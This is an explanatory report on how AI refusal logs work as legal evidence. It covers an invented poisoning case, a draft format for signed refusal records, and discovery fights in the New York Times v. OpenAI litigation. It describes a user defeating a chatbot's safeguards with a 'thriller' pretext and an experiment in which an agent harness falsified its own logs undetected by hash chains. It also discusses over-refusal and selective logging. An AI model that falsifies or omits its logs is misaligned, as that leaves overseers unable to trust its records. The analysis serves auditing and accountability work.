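# Refusal Records as Legal Evidence and the Incentives They Create for AI Developers

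## What is a refusal record, and why would a court care about one?

A refusal record is a stored entry showing that an AI system, or a filter around it, declined a request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude decline requests every day, such as those for help with weapons or malware, and their developers keep at least some record of these refusals for a while. Most of these records never leave the company's servers. They start to matter when someone gets hurt and sues, or when a regulator wants to know how a safeguard performed.

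Kamimura (2026) has proposed a draft standard format for a stricter kind of refusal record, which a developer would sign and register with an outside log so that others could detect later changes. No court is known to have ruled on a record of this kind, but courts already see ordinary refusal records, usually as part of a chat log.

### An invented case

Suppose a man named Cole uses a chatbot one Monday evening. The injured person, Adler, is his neighbour and has never used the product.

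| When | What happens | What the developer may hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 21:14 | Cole asks how to make a poisonous gas at home. The model declines in its own words. | The request and the reply, as ordinary chat text |
| 21:16 | He asks again, more bluntly. A filter stops the request. | An entry with the time, the model and a category of harm |
| 21:20 | He writes that he has not slept for days. The model gives him the number of a crisis line. | Chat text, perhaps with a note that a crisis message went out |
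| 21:31 | He says he is writing a thriller and wants the scene to be accurate. The model answers. A monitoring program marks the chat as possible violence but does not stop it. | The request, the full answer and a safety flag |
| Friday | The gas damages Adler's lungs. | Nothing |
| Saturday | An employee reads the flagged chat and closes the account. | A ban entry, with reasons and the reviewer's notes |

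This scenario is plausible. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safety features work more reliably in short conversations than in long or repeated ones. The entry that matters most to Adler is the answer at 21:31, which is not a refusal record. The two refusals are significant because that answer followed fifteen minutes later.

### Five different events

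People tend to call everything in that table "refusing", which hides differences that a court would care about.

At 21:14 the model itself refused in prose. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals of this type as standard text responses, so no special marker separates them from other replies. A useful record would hold the request, the reply, the time and the model version. A person or another program would still have to classify the reply as a refusal afterwards, and a vague, partial answer with cautions could be classified either way.

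The block at 21:16 came from a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. A filter leaves a tidier entry. The sample in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has an identifying number, the name of the model, a stop reason of "refusal", a policy category, a one-sentence explanation and a count of the text processed. The category and explanation can both be empty when the refusal fits none of the named categories. The sample does not contain the request, so unless the developer also keeps the chat, the entry proves that a filter declined something but not what it was.

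Even counting blocks takes some care. Anthropic's system returns a block as a successful response, so a customer who watches only for errors will miss it. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has a filter that returns an error naming the category. Anthropic also lets customers pass a declined request automatically to a second Claude model, reasoning that safeguards should match each model's capabilities. The second model may well answer, so the same request can be both refused and answered. For about an hour afterwards, the conversation's later turns can go straight to the second model, and those turns carry no refusal marker because no model declined them.

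At 21:20 the model redirected Cole to help without refusing anything, though a redirection can also accompany a refusal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes showing people local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directing them to emergency help. OpenAI (2025) has also described a real-time router for sensitive conversations. A record of a redirection would include the user's message, the resource offered and any routing decision, but usually no finding that the user had broken a rule.

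A safety flag is an internal mark that a message or account may involve harm, whether or not the system refused. Microsoft's documented filter data has separate "detected" and "filtered" fields for attempts to talk a model out of its rules, so a system can flag a message and still let it through, as happened at 21:31. The automatic part of the record would be a category, a severity or score, and a time. At OpenAI, trained staff then assess flagged activity in context and may find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it, which adds a human judgement to the file.

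Unlike a refusal, which concerns one request, an account ban concerns the person. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings and restrictions as well as termination, and says the company may give the user its reasons and hear an appeal. The ban record would list the account, the rule, the conversations the reviewer relied on and the result of any appeal. OpenAI reserves police reports for conversations that indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, so a file might also show that staff considered making a report and decided against it.

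Some of these records last longer than others. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its developer platform for up to 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, though some approved customers can have their content left out. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the text of flagged chats from its consumer products for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Both companies allow for longer storage where the law requires it. But if nobody asks for a chat before its text is deleted, a court could have a score and no conversation to compare it with.

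### The law in outline

Adler's claim would fall under tort law, which deals with harm that one party's wrongful or injurious conduct causes to another. In the United States this is mostly state law. Her lawyers would probably start with negligence, meaning roughly that the developer was careless and that the carelessness hurt her. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what a plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove:

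- **Duty.** The developer owed Adler some level of care. This is harder for her than it would be for a customer, since she had no dealings with the company.
- **Breach.** The developer fell short of that care, perhaps by letting a thin story about a thriller defeat safeguards that had just worked twice.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough for the law to count. Defendants typically answer only for injuries they could reasonably anticipate.
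- **Damage.** Adler suffered an injury that the law recognises. Damaged lungs qualify. Purely financial losses often do not.

*The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, from Lewis & Clark Law School, explains that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, which means she must convince the court of every element of her case. The standard in a civil case is lower than in a criminal one. *An Introduction to American Tort Law* describes it as a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning she must show that her version is more likely than not. If the logs are missing and the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses.

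Her second route is product liability. She would have to show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law written by legal experts, sorts defects into three kinds. Courts have widely adopted this scheme, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law school casebook chapter.

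A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit, such as a badly fitted part in one car. The nearest equivalent for Cole's chatbot might be a server on which the filter failed to load. A design defect affects every unit because the plan itself is unsafe. Adler might say that a filter is badly designed if it reads each message in isolation and so ignores two refusals from the same fifteen minutes. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings, for example about safeguards that weaken in long chats.

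It is uncertain how well any of this fits software. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service, not a "product", and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to chatbots. Not every state follows the Restatement, either. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt its product liability provisions, though it acknowledged that some of the Restatement's principles had informed its thinking.

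Discovery and evidentiary privilege matter as much as the elements. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents and data. Adler depends on it because she never saw the chat. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, argue that even claims with merit often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are in proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. An evidentiary privilege is a rule that keeps certain records, such as a lawyer's confidential advice to a client, out of discovery or out of court, however useful they would be.

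### One entry, two uses

Go back to the block at 21:16 and give it to both sets of lawyers.

The developer's lawyer would say that the filter did what a careful company builds a filter to do. It recognised a dangerous request and stopped it, and Cole then lied to get around it. The law firm Hogan Lovells says more generally that audit trails and records of incident detection can influence whether arguments about causation end early or continue into expensive discovery.

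Adler's lawyer would read out the same line, ask about the following fifteen minutes, and point out that the developer's own system had put this user's request into a category of serious harm and then helped him. Lawyers call this notice, meaning proof that a defendant knew, or should have known, of a danger. Companies' lawyers expect this argument. *Product Liability and Safety* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes plaintiffs arguing that an AI company "knew, or should have known" that users would rely on its system's outputs, and supporting the claim with internal design discussions and test data obtained in discovery.

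Both readings can be correct because they concern different parts of the claim. The block helps the developer on breach, since it is evidence of care, but it also helps Adler on whether the injury was foreseeable. On causation it could help either side. Cole had to deceive the system, which makes him look like the real cause, but he also kept asking, which suggests that he did not yet have what he needed. The same pattern has already appeared in litigation over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions to seek professional help, in a case about a user whose account it had flagged and banned months before the attack.

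How much notice a single entry gives is debatable, though. No employee had read the 21:16 block when the model answered at 21:31, and a database entry does not obviously amount to knowledge on the company's part. The answer also depends on how often the filter is wrong, because a block is a weak warning about Cole if nearly everyone the filter stops is harmless.

Filters sometimes block harmless content. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's help site, a software developer describes a French instruction telling a chatbot to ask whether users preferred the formal or informal word for "you". The filter blocked the output as sexual content of medium severity. Anthropic warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger its cyber category. When a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in categories where it measures few false positives,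 and as of September 2026 those categories did not include cyber.

Over-refusal means declining requests that would have been safe and useful to answer. Record-keeping might encourage it because a plaintiff can show a jury the record of a harmful answer, while the record of a needless refusal looks like caution. The person who was refused help with their French chatbot is also unlikely to sue. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore decide that needless refusals are less risky. But annoyed customers leave, and a plaintiff could offer each extra refusal as evidence that the developer was on notice of a danger.

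The other worry is selective logging, which means recording, classifying or keeping events in a way that favours the record keeper. The developer chooses what to store, what to call it and when to delete it, and it knows which entries tend to help in court. Without falsifying anything, it could count the crisis message at 21:20 as a refusal, raising the total from two to three. It could also keep filter blocks for years and safety flags for a month, or stop producing flags that nobody has time to review. Written promises about logging are risky too, because plaintiffs may cite a company's internal AI policies as the standard of care it failed to meet, as Corporate Compliance Insights notes. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer to promise less and keep less, though a developer that kept nothing could not prove that its filter stopped Cole at 21:16.

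## What can a verifiable refusal record prove?

Suppose the developer in Adler's case had kept verifiable refusal records, signing each one and registering it with an outside log. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) describes how a developer could do this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Kamimura, of the VeritasChain Standards Organization, submitted it as an individual. The IETF has not endorsed it, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The current version (04, October 2026) expires in April 2027.

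Kamimura was responding to the January 2026 episode involving the chatbot Grok, when outsiders could not check the provider's claim that its moderation was working. Kamimura knows of no implementation of the format outside VeritasChain, and nobody has assessed VeritasChain's own proof of concept against the draft. A companion specification, CAP-SRP (for "Safe Refusal Provenance"), defines an evidence pack as a bundle of entries, receipts and keys for an outside examiner. According to the draft, no regulatory, judicial or audit proceeding has accepted an evidence pack containing these records.

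### From request to receipt

When a request arrives, the system writes an entry called an ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. It then runs its checks and writes one outcome: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced content, or ERROR if something broke. Every entry has a type, an identifying number, a time and the name of the system that issued it. The rest varies:

| Entry | What else it must contain | What it may contain |
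|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A hash of the prompt and the type of input | Session, pseudonymous user, model, content policy |
| DENY | The number of the ATTEMPT it answers | Category of harm, risk score, reason, whether a human reviewer took part |
| GENERATE | The number of the ATTEMPT it answers | A hash of the output |
| ERROR | The number of the ATTEMPT it answers | An error code and message |

A developer that wrote its first entry after the safety check could log only the requests it handled well. Writing the ATTEMPT before the check commits the developer to a record before anyone knows how the request will turn out, and an auditor can see any ATTEMPT that never gets an outcome. Kamimura claimed in version 03 that this ordering "prevents" selective logging, but in version 04 claims only that it makes some selective logging detectable.

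The ATTEMPT contains a hash of the user's request instead of its text. A hash is a fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a text. Kamimura requires SHA-256 or a stronger formula. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash. If the developer later produces a chat log, an expert can hash the request in it and compare the result with the hash in the ATTEMPT. A match shows that the request in the log is the text the developer originally hashed.

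The developer then signs the entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this entry, and the check fails if someone has since changed a single character. The signature is evidence of who signed the entry, but not that what it says is true.

Finally, the developer sends the signed entry to a transparency service, an outside organisation that keeps a log it only adds to. The service records the entry and returns a receipt proving the entry is in the log. Kamimura borrows this step from the IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a general scheme for signed statements that compares registration to notarization. Like a notary with a document, the service can confirm that the developer presented the entry on a certain day without vouching for anything in it.

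To verify one refusal, an auditor checks that both receipts and both signatures are valid, that the DENY points to the right ATTEMPT, and that the outcome's timestamp is not earlier than the attempt's. If so, the auditor knows that the developer claimed to have refused a request with this hash, that it made the claim no later than when the service registered it, and that nobody has altered the entry since. This is useful in a dispute over timing. The developer could not invent the 21:16 block after hearing from Adler's lawyers, because the service would have registered the new entry too late.

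### Balancing the books

Kamimura calls the central rule the completeness invariant. Every registered ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome, so the numbers must satisfy:

> |ATTEMPT| = |DENY| + |GENERATE| + |ERROR|

The bars mean "the number of". Say a system logs 1,000 attempts in a day and answers 940 of them, refuses 50 and fails on 10:

> 1,000 = 50 + 940 + 10

An auditor also has to match the entries one by one. If one ATTEMPT has no outcome and another has two, both break the rule, but the errors cancel out in the totals.

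Now suppose that five of the 940 answers were harmful and the developer wants to be rid of them. If it deletes only the five GENERATE entries, the outcomes add up to 995, and five attempts have no outcome. An auditor would ask about those. So the developer deletes the five ATTEMPT entries as well:

> 995 = 50 + 935 + 10

Kamimura acknowledges as a weakness that removing an ATTEMPT together with its outcome preserves the invariant. Every remaining signature also stays valid.

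To expose the deletion, the auditor needs evidence of which entries once existed, held outside the developer's control. The transparency service's log would be enough if the developer registered every entry on the day it was made. The log would then have 2,000 entries, and comparing it with the 1,990 the developer handed over would reveal the missing ten. The developer could also have committed publicly to each batch of entries and the number in it, an idea that the draft links to a broader scheme, Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (2026). Customers could help too, if they had receipts. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that returns a signed receipt with each decision, so that a client who keeps one can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. Kamimura tells the developer to store the receipts but does not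 require it to give users a copy.

Whether the comparison reveals missing entries depends heavily on how quickly the developer registers them. Kamimura recommends registration but doesn't require it, and suggests doing it daily for voluntary transparency, within minutes where a regulator requires records, and within seconds for the highest assurance. Daily registration gives a developer hours to delete five pairs before any outsider has seen them. The service's log would then also hold 1,990 entries, so the comparison would not reveal the deletion.

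A dishonest transparency service might show one version of its log to a regulator and another to a plaintiff. Auditors can guard against this by comparing what the service has shown each of them, and developers can guard against it by registering with several services. The format offers no protection if the developer and the service collude. Even an honest service does not check the invariant, which Kamimura leaves to auditors, so a developer can hold a valid receipt for every entry in a log that violates it.

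### What the entries leave out

If a system bypasses the log, an auditor will find no evidence of it. Kamimura suggests that hardware that can verify what software a machine is running might partly solve this problem, but says it would not prove that the developer logged every request.

The record also cannot show that a refusal was right. Kamimura accepts that an entry shows only that the developer claimed to have refused, and when, not whether it should have. The filter that mistook a French instruction about formal and informal pronouns for sexual content could have produced a properly formed DENY entry, with a category and a risk score. The format also does not test whether the system really withheld the answer. If a developer labelled its five harmful answers as refusals before registering them, its totals would still balance, as 1,000 = 55 + 935 + 10.

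Even an honest developer would find some events hard to label. The format has no outcome for redirecting someone, so the developer would have to log the crisis message at 21:20 as either a GENERATE or a DENY, and either choice would satisfy the invariant. The format also has no standard field for the safety flag at 21:31, though developers may add their own. When a filter blocks a request and a second model automatically answers it, the developer must either log two attempts or omit the block, because each attempt can have only one outcome.

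Nobody can read a user's prompt from its hash. Kamimura's sample entry contains a prompt hash beginning 7f83b165, which is the start of the SHA-256 hash of "Hello World!". Without the exclamation mark, the hash begins a591a6d4. Changing a character or a word produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Cryptographers design hash functions this way because similar hashes for similar texts would reveal what the texts had in common.

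This is a serious problem for Adler. Cole asked for much the same thing three times in different words, so his ATTEMPT entries would hold three unrelated hashes. Adler's case depends on showing that the system answered at 21:31 what it had refused at 21:14 and 21:16, and the hashes cannot show that if the chat text is gone. A session number would at least prove that the requests came from one conversation, but the format lets developers omit both the session number and the pseudonymous code for the user.

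Anyone with a list of likely prompts can sometimes identify a recorded prompt by hashing each one and looking for a match. The sample entry can be identified this way. Kamimura treats this as a privacy risk and recommends access controls, rate limits and limited retention. The same method could help a plaintiff who has the exact text, perhaps from the user's phone. It fails if her copy differs by a space, or if the developer hashed the prompt together with hidden instructions.

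Kamimura says a developer must not store the original prompt. This apparently applies to the refusal log, since the stated aim is to keep harmful material from accumulating there. Adler would want the developer to have kept the chat elsewhere. With both the chat and the log, she could read the conversation and use the hashes to check that nobody had rewritten Cole's side of it. She could check the model's answer the same way only if the developer had included the optional output hash.

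### Integrity is not completeness

The five missing answers are an example of a general problem. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every event has an entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that signatures and similar tools protect a log's integrity but cannot establish that it is complete.

The proof compares two possible histories of an AI agent, a program that can act on someone's behalf, here by sending emails. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and omits it from its log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. But the claim "a person approved every email" is true only in the first history, so an auditor who never wants to be wrong must answer "undecidable". Signing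 the log doesn't help, because the signature doesn't cover the omitted email.

Zhao also points out an asymmetry. One authenticated violation can contradict a claim about every action, while supporting such a claim takes evidence that nothing is missing. If a developer says it always refuses requests for poisonous gas, a single GENERATE entry matched to Cole's request at 21:31 would refute the claim, but no number of DENY entries would prove it. On sweeping claims, the record is therefore more useful to the person suing than to the developer. It serves the developer better on narrow claims, such as that a filter stopped this particular request at this particular time. Even then, the court would have to trust the developer's label. The proof assumes that a company may omit actions but never invents them, and a developer in trouble might want to invent a refusal.

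A second record, written by someone else, can reveal what a signed log omits. Zhao imagines an agent's signed log that lists three emails and passes verification, while the company's mail gateway has delivered four. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent might have sent the fourth email outside its usual path, or a person might have used the same account.

Zhao cites an experiment on real software by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness. Each entry in the chain includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. They then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it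 added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the harness computed it from the already falsified log. A separate log of the traffic between harness and model, which the harness could not alter, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had planted. In a harder one, they fixed their checking rules before the runs and used a model from a different company. The outside log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or altered text raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Reading only the harness's log worked much less well. On an earlier set of altered records, the AI reader best at telling altered records from clean ones noticed about half the changes, and a panel of people noticed 37%.

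They also found a gap in the logs that nobody had put there deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs. The one-call limit is a formatting rule unrelated to safety, but the log looked complete even though a rejection was missing. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

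It is less clear who would keep the second record for a chatbot. In the harder test, the harness and the model came from different organisations, so the model's provider had its own copy of every exchange, and all 708 copies matched the outside log. When a company runs its own chatbot on its own model, there is no separate provider to keep a second copy. Business customers who reach a model through the developer's platform can log what they send and receive, but in Cole's case the only independent copy might be on his phone, and he has reasons to delete it.

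### The price of recording first

An ATTEMPT written before the safety check is of little use if a crash can then erase it. Kamimura fixes the order of the entries but does not require the system to save each one to disk before it answers the user. Several engineers have built stricter systems, usually called fail-closed, which give no decision unless they have first saved a record of it. These systems mostly control agents' actions, such as payments or database queries, and the engineers have measured the overhead of the stricter rule.

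Beshane compared two ways of keeping signed records on one computer. When the system passed each record to the operating system and answered without waiting for the disk, it handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for the disk each time, it handled about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Extra worker threads did not help, because the records had to be added to the log one at a time to keep their order.

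A person waiting for a chatbot would not notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) reports similar figures for a system that holds back an agent's action until the record of the decision is safe. The system added a median of 5.39 milliseconds when handling one action at a time and 13.46 milliseconds with eight at once. In a trial with a lending workflow, the model took more than a second per application. Under a heavy load of 256 actions at once, the median delay rose to about 66 milliseconds, against a target of 25.

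Capacity is a bigger constraint than delay. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that keeps a separate hash chain for each customer. One customer's chain typically sustained 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of them within half a second. At low load, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. Chains run independently, so a large service could run many in parallel. Kamimura's format needs two entries for every request, which might roughly halve the rate per chain. The engineering expense is probably manageable for a company that already runs large AI models.

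A refusal log can survive breakdowns in the developer's service. Shaw made the service's parts crash, freeze, slow down or run out of storage in 13 ways. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had a record. Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Crashes now erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still passed verification, because a chain missing only its newest entries is still valid. A developer could therefore lose evidence by accident, and neither it nor an auditor would see the loss in the log.

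Fail-closed systems also turn users away when they cannot complete and record a decision. In Shaw's tests, which caused faults far more often than they would occur in real use, 29,166 requests got a "service unavailable" message for this reason. This may look like a refusal to the user, but the system has made no judgement about the request and usually has no record of one. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) found similar drawbacks in a system for agents' actions. The version with full record-keeping ran at about one-seventh the speed of a version without such safeguards. When Xu prevented the system from writing evidence, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved, because the system would not mark an action as finished without its record.

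All four authors tested their own prototypes on small setups, and none measured a chatbot's refusals. In Shaw's fault tests, the service never had to enforce a denial. The figures therefore give a rough idea of the overhead, but they can't be used to predict what it would be at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Shaw also found that the service recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the client software would normally have stopped waiting. An entry therefore showed that the service had made a decision, but not whether anyone had acted on it. Similarly, a GENERATE entry for 21:31 would show that the developer's system logged an answer to Cole's request, but Adler would still need other evidence that the answer reached his screen.

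## Can the other side obtain the records, and will a court admit them?

Adler has never seen Cole's chat, so before she can argue about what the records prove, she has to get them from the developer and persuade a judge to let a jury see them. The best guide to the first step is the copyright litigation against OpenAI in the federal court in Manhattan. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, other news publishers and a group of authors brought similar cases, and the courts combined them for the stages before trial. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI copied their work to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats passages of it to users, which both sides call regurgitation. To show how often this happens, the plaintiffs, like Adler, need the defendant's records of its chatbot's conversations with other people.

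### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep all its chat logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles most of the discovery disputes, refused at first. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, she asked instead whether the company could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or remove identifying details from them.

The publishers tried again in May, and Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) declined to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the cases, let the order stand in June. Under an agreement between the two sides, OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025,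 but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

A judge can therefore override a developer's deletion schedule. Adler would need a much narrower order to preserve the chat itself, covering only Cole's account. She might want a broader one to preserve records of how often the filter stopped similar requests and how often it failed to.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first wanted a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. In their later motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they say they accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million as a first step, and that OpenAI then refused to hand over all of it. OpenAI wanted to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations involving the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this plan.

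OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. According to the National Law Review's summary, Wang answered that conversations without any of the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, and it depends partly on what the copier's product does and whether it replaces the original. Wang's point seems right to me arithmetically, because calculating how often a chatbot copies requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't.

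OpenAI's other objection was privacy. In an updated brief in December, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale would violate the rule that discovery must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Wang accepted that the users' privacy mattered but thought three safeguards adequately protected it: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the lawyers could do with the data.

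Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

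Adler could more easily defend her request as relevant. But she needs Cole's conversation in particular, so removing his name would not protect his privacy, and she would have to rely on restrictions on who could read it. The New York safeguards would fit other people's refused requests, which she might want as evidence of how well the filter worked.

Logs produced under a court order may still be unreadable. OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations in December 2025 after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. According to a hearing transcript quoted by the News Plaintiffs, Wang called the redacted logs "unusable" in January. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before fact discovery ended.

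### Project Giraffe and the blocked outputs

The publishers also wanted to know what OpenAI had done to stop ChatGPT from copying. Moreno (2026) reports in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* that the publishers describe Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI effort, as an attempt to identify and block infringing outputs.

OpenAI (2026) described the filter in its court papers. The company could not compare every answer with the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so it ran tests to find the passages its models were most likely to repeat. It loaded those passages into a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that quickly checks whether a piece of text is probably on a list. The filter screened answers as the model produced them.

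The publishers say the project began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and that by June 2023 its staff had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce those conversations and a second set of 10 million. In the order, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Wang also told the two sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that all 88 million logs predate OpenAI's filter.

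The date matters because a filter changes what the chat logs can show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model generates copies of protected text 1,003 times in a month and the filter blocks all but three. OpenAI could use a record of the blocked outputs to show that its filter caught 99.7% of the copies. The same record would also support a claim by the publishers that the model generated 1,000 more copies than the delivered answers show. Logs from before the filter give the publishers some of the same information without any record of blocks.

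OpenAI has since cited both kinds of safeguard in its own defence. In September 2026 it asked Stein to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that its copying was fair use. OpenAI told him that it trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and that its internal evaluations showed this training was "enormously successful". Its expert had searched 95 million outputs from the 20 million conversations and found 14 that repeated text from the books in the case.

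OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports 24 instances of verbatim copying from the news articles, or 0.00012% of conversations, and says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. If these figures are right, users seldom received copied articles in this sample. The low rate doesn't show whether the model seldom copies or a filter often intervenes.

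OpenAI had trouble explaining the filter under oath. Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re*, found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify about Project Giraffe was not adequately prepared. He had prepared for two to five hours and had spoken only to lawyers. He could not estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on the filter or say whether it contained any New York Times text. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times, and Wang found that the objections and the resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

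A company's designated witness speaks for the company, so a court can hold the company to an answer of "I don't know". If Adler's lawyers asked why the filter stopped Cole at 21:16 but not at 21:31, the developer would need a witness who could answer. Otherwise, it might struggle to offer an explanation at trial.

### When the logs are gone

Spoliation means losing or destroying evidence that one had a duty to keep. For electronic data in the federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the consequences. A judge works through it roughly as follows:

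1. **Duty.** The party must have had a duty to keep the data, which begins once it is in a lawsuit or should reasonably expect one.
2. **Fault.** It must have lost the data by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The rule does not demand perfection.
3. **Replacement.** If other discovery can restore or replace the data, the rule provides no remedy.
4. **Prejudice.** If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. Examples are barring related evidence, letting the jury hear about the loss, and making the party at fault pay costs.
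5. **Intent.** Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the data may the judge presume that the data was unfavourable, give the jury an adverse inference instruction, or end the case in the other side's favour.

Carelessness, however serious, does not satisfy the last step. Before 2015, some federal courts, including the appeals court that covers New York, allowed an adverse inference for negligence, but the drafters of the present rule deliberately rejected that approach. But the party asking for the inference has to prove intent only on the balance of probabilities, and judges can infer intent from the circumstances.

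The News Plaintiffs asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They say it also compressed tens of billions more on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. They also say that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the 20 million conversations in the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of what it called a processing error.

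The publishers' most damaging allegation, if true, concerns OpenAI's repeated statements to the court that it had no tool for searching its output logs for their content. They allege that Project Giraffe had already built one, and that OpenAI had searched the logs of its developer platform for the examples in the Times's complaint soon after receiving it. Redactions hide much of the testimony they cite. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported the motion for the Associated Press in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, describing it as an escalation in a fight that could shape the future of the news industry.

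OpenAI replied in August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that, in OpenAI's view, the complaints attack routine discovery practices and mischaracterize events.

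As of early December 2026, no ruling on the motion appears to be public. Wang has found that OpenAI's witness was unprepared and that its lawyer obstructed the questioning, but she put off deciding whether to impose sanctions for that conduct. At a hearing in February, she described compliance with her May 2025 order as an "ongoing issue". Neither she nor Stein is known to have found that OpenAI destroyed evidence to keep it from the publishers.

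The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million, to find that the logs contained "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. The ruling matters a great deal because OpenAI's low rates come from that sample. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes the September filings as a critical new phase before a possible trial.

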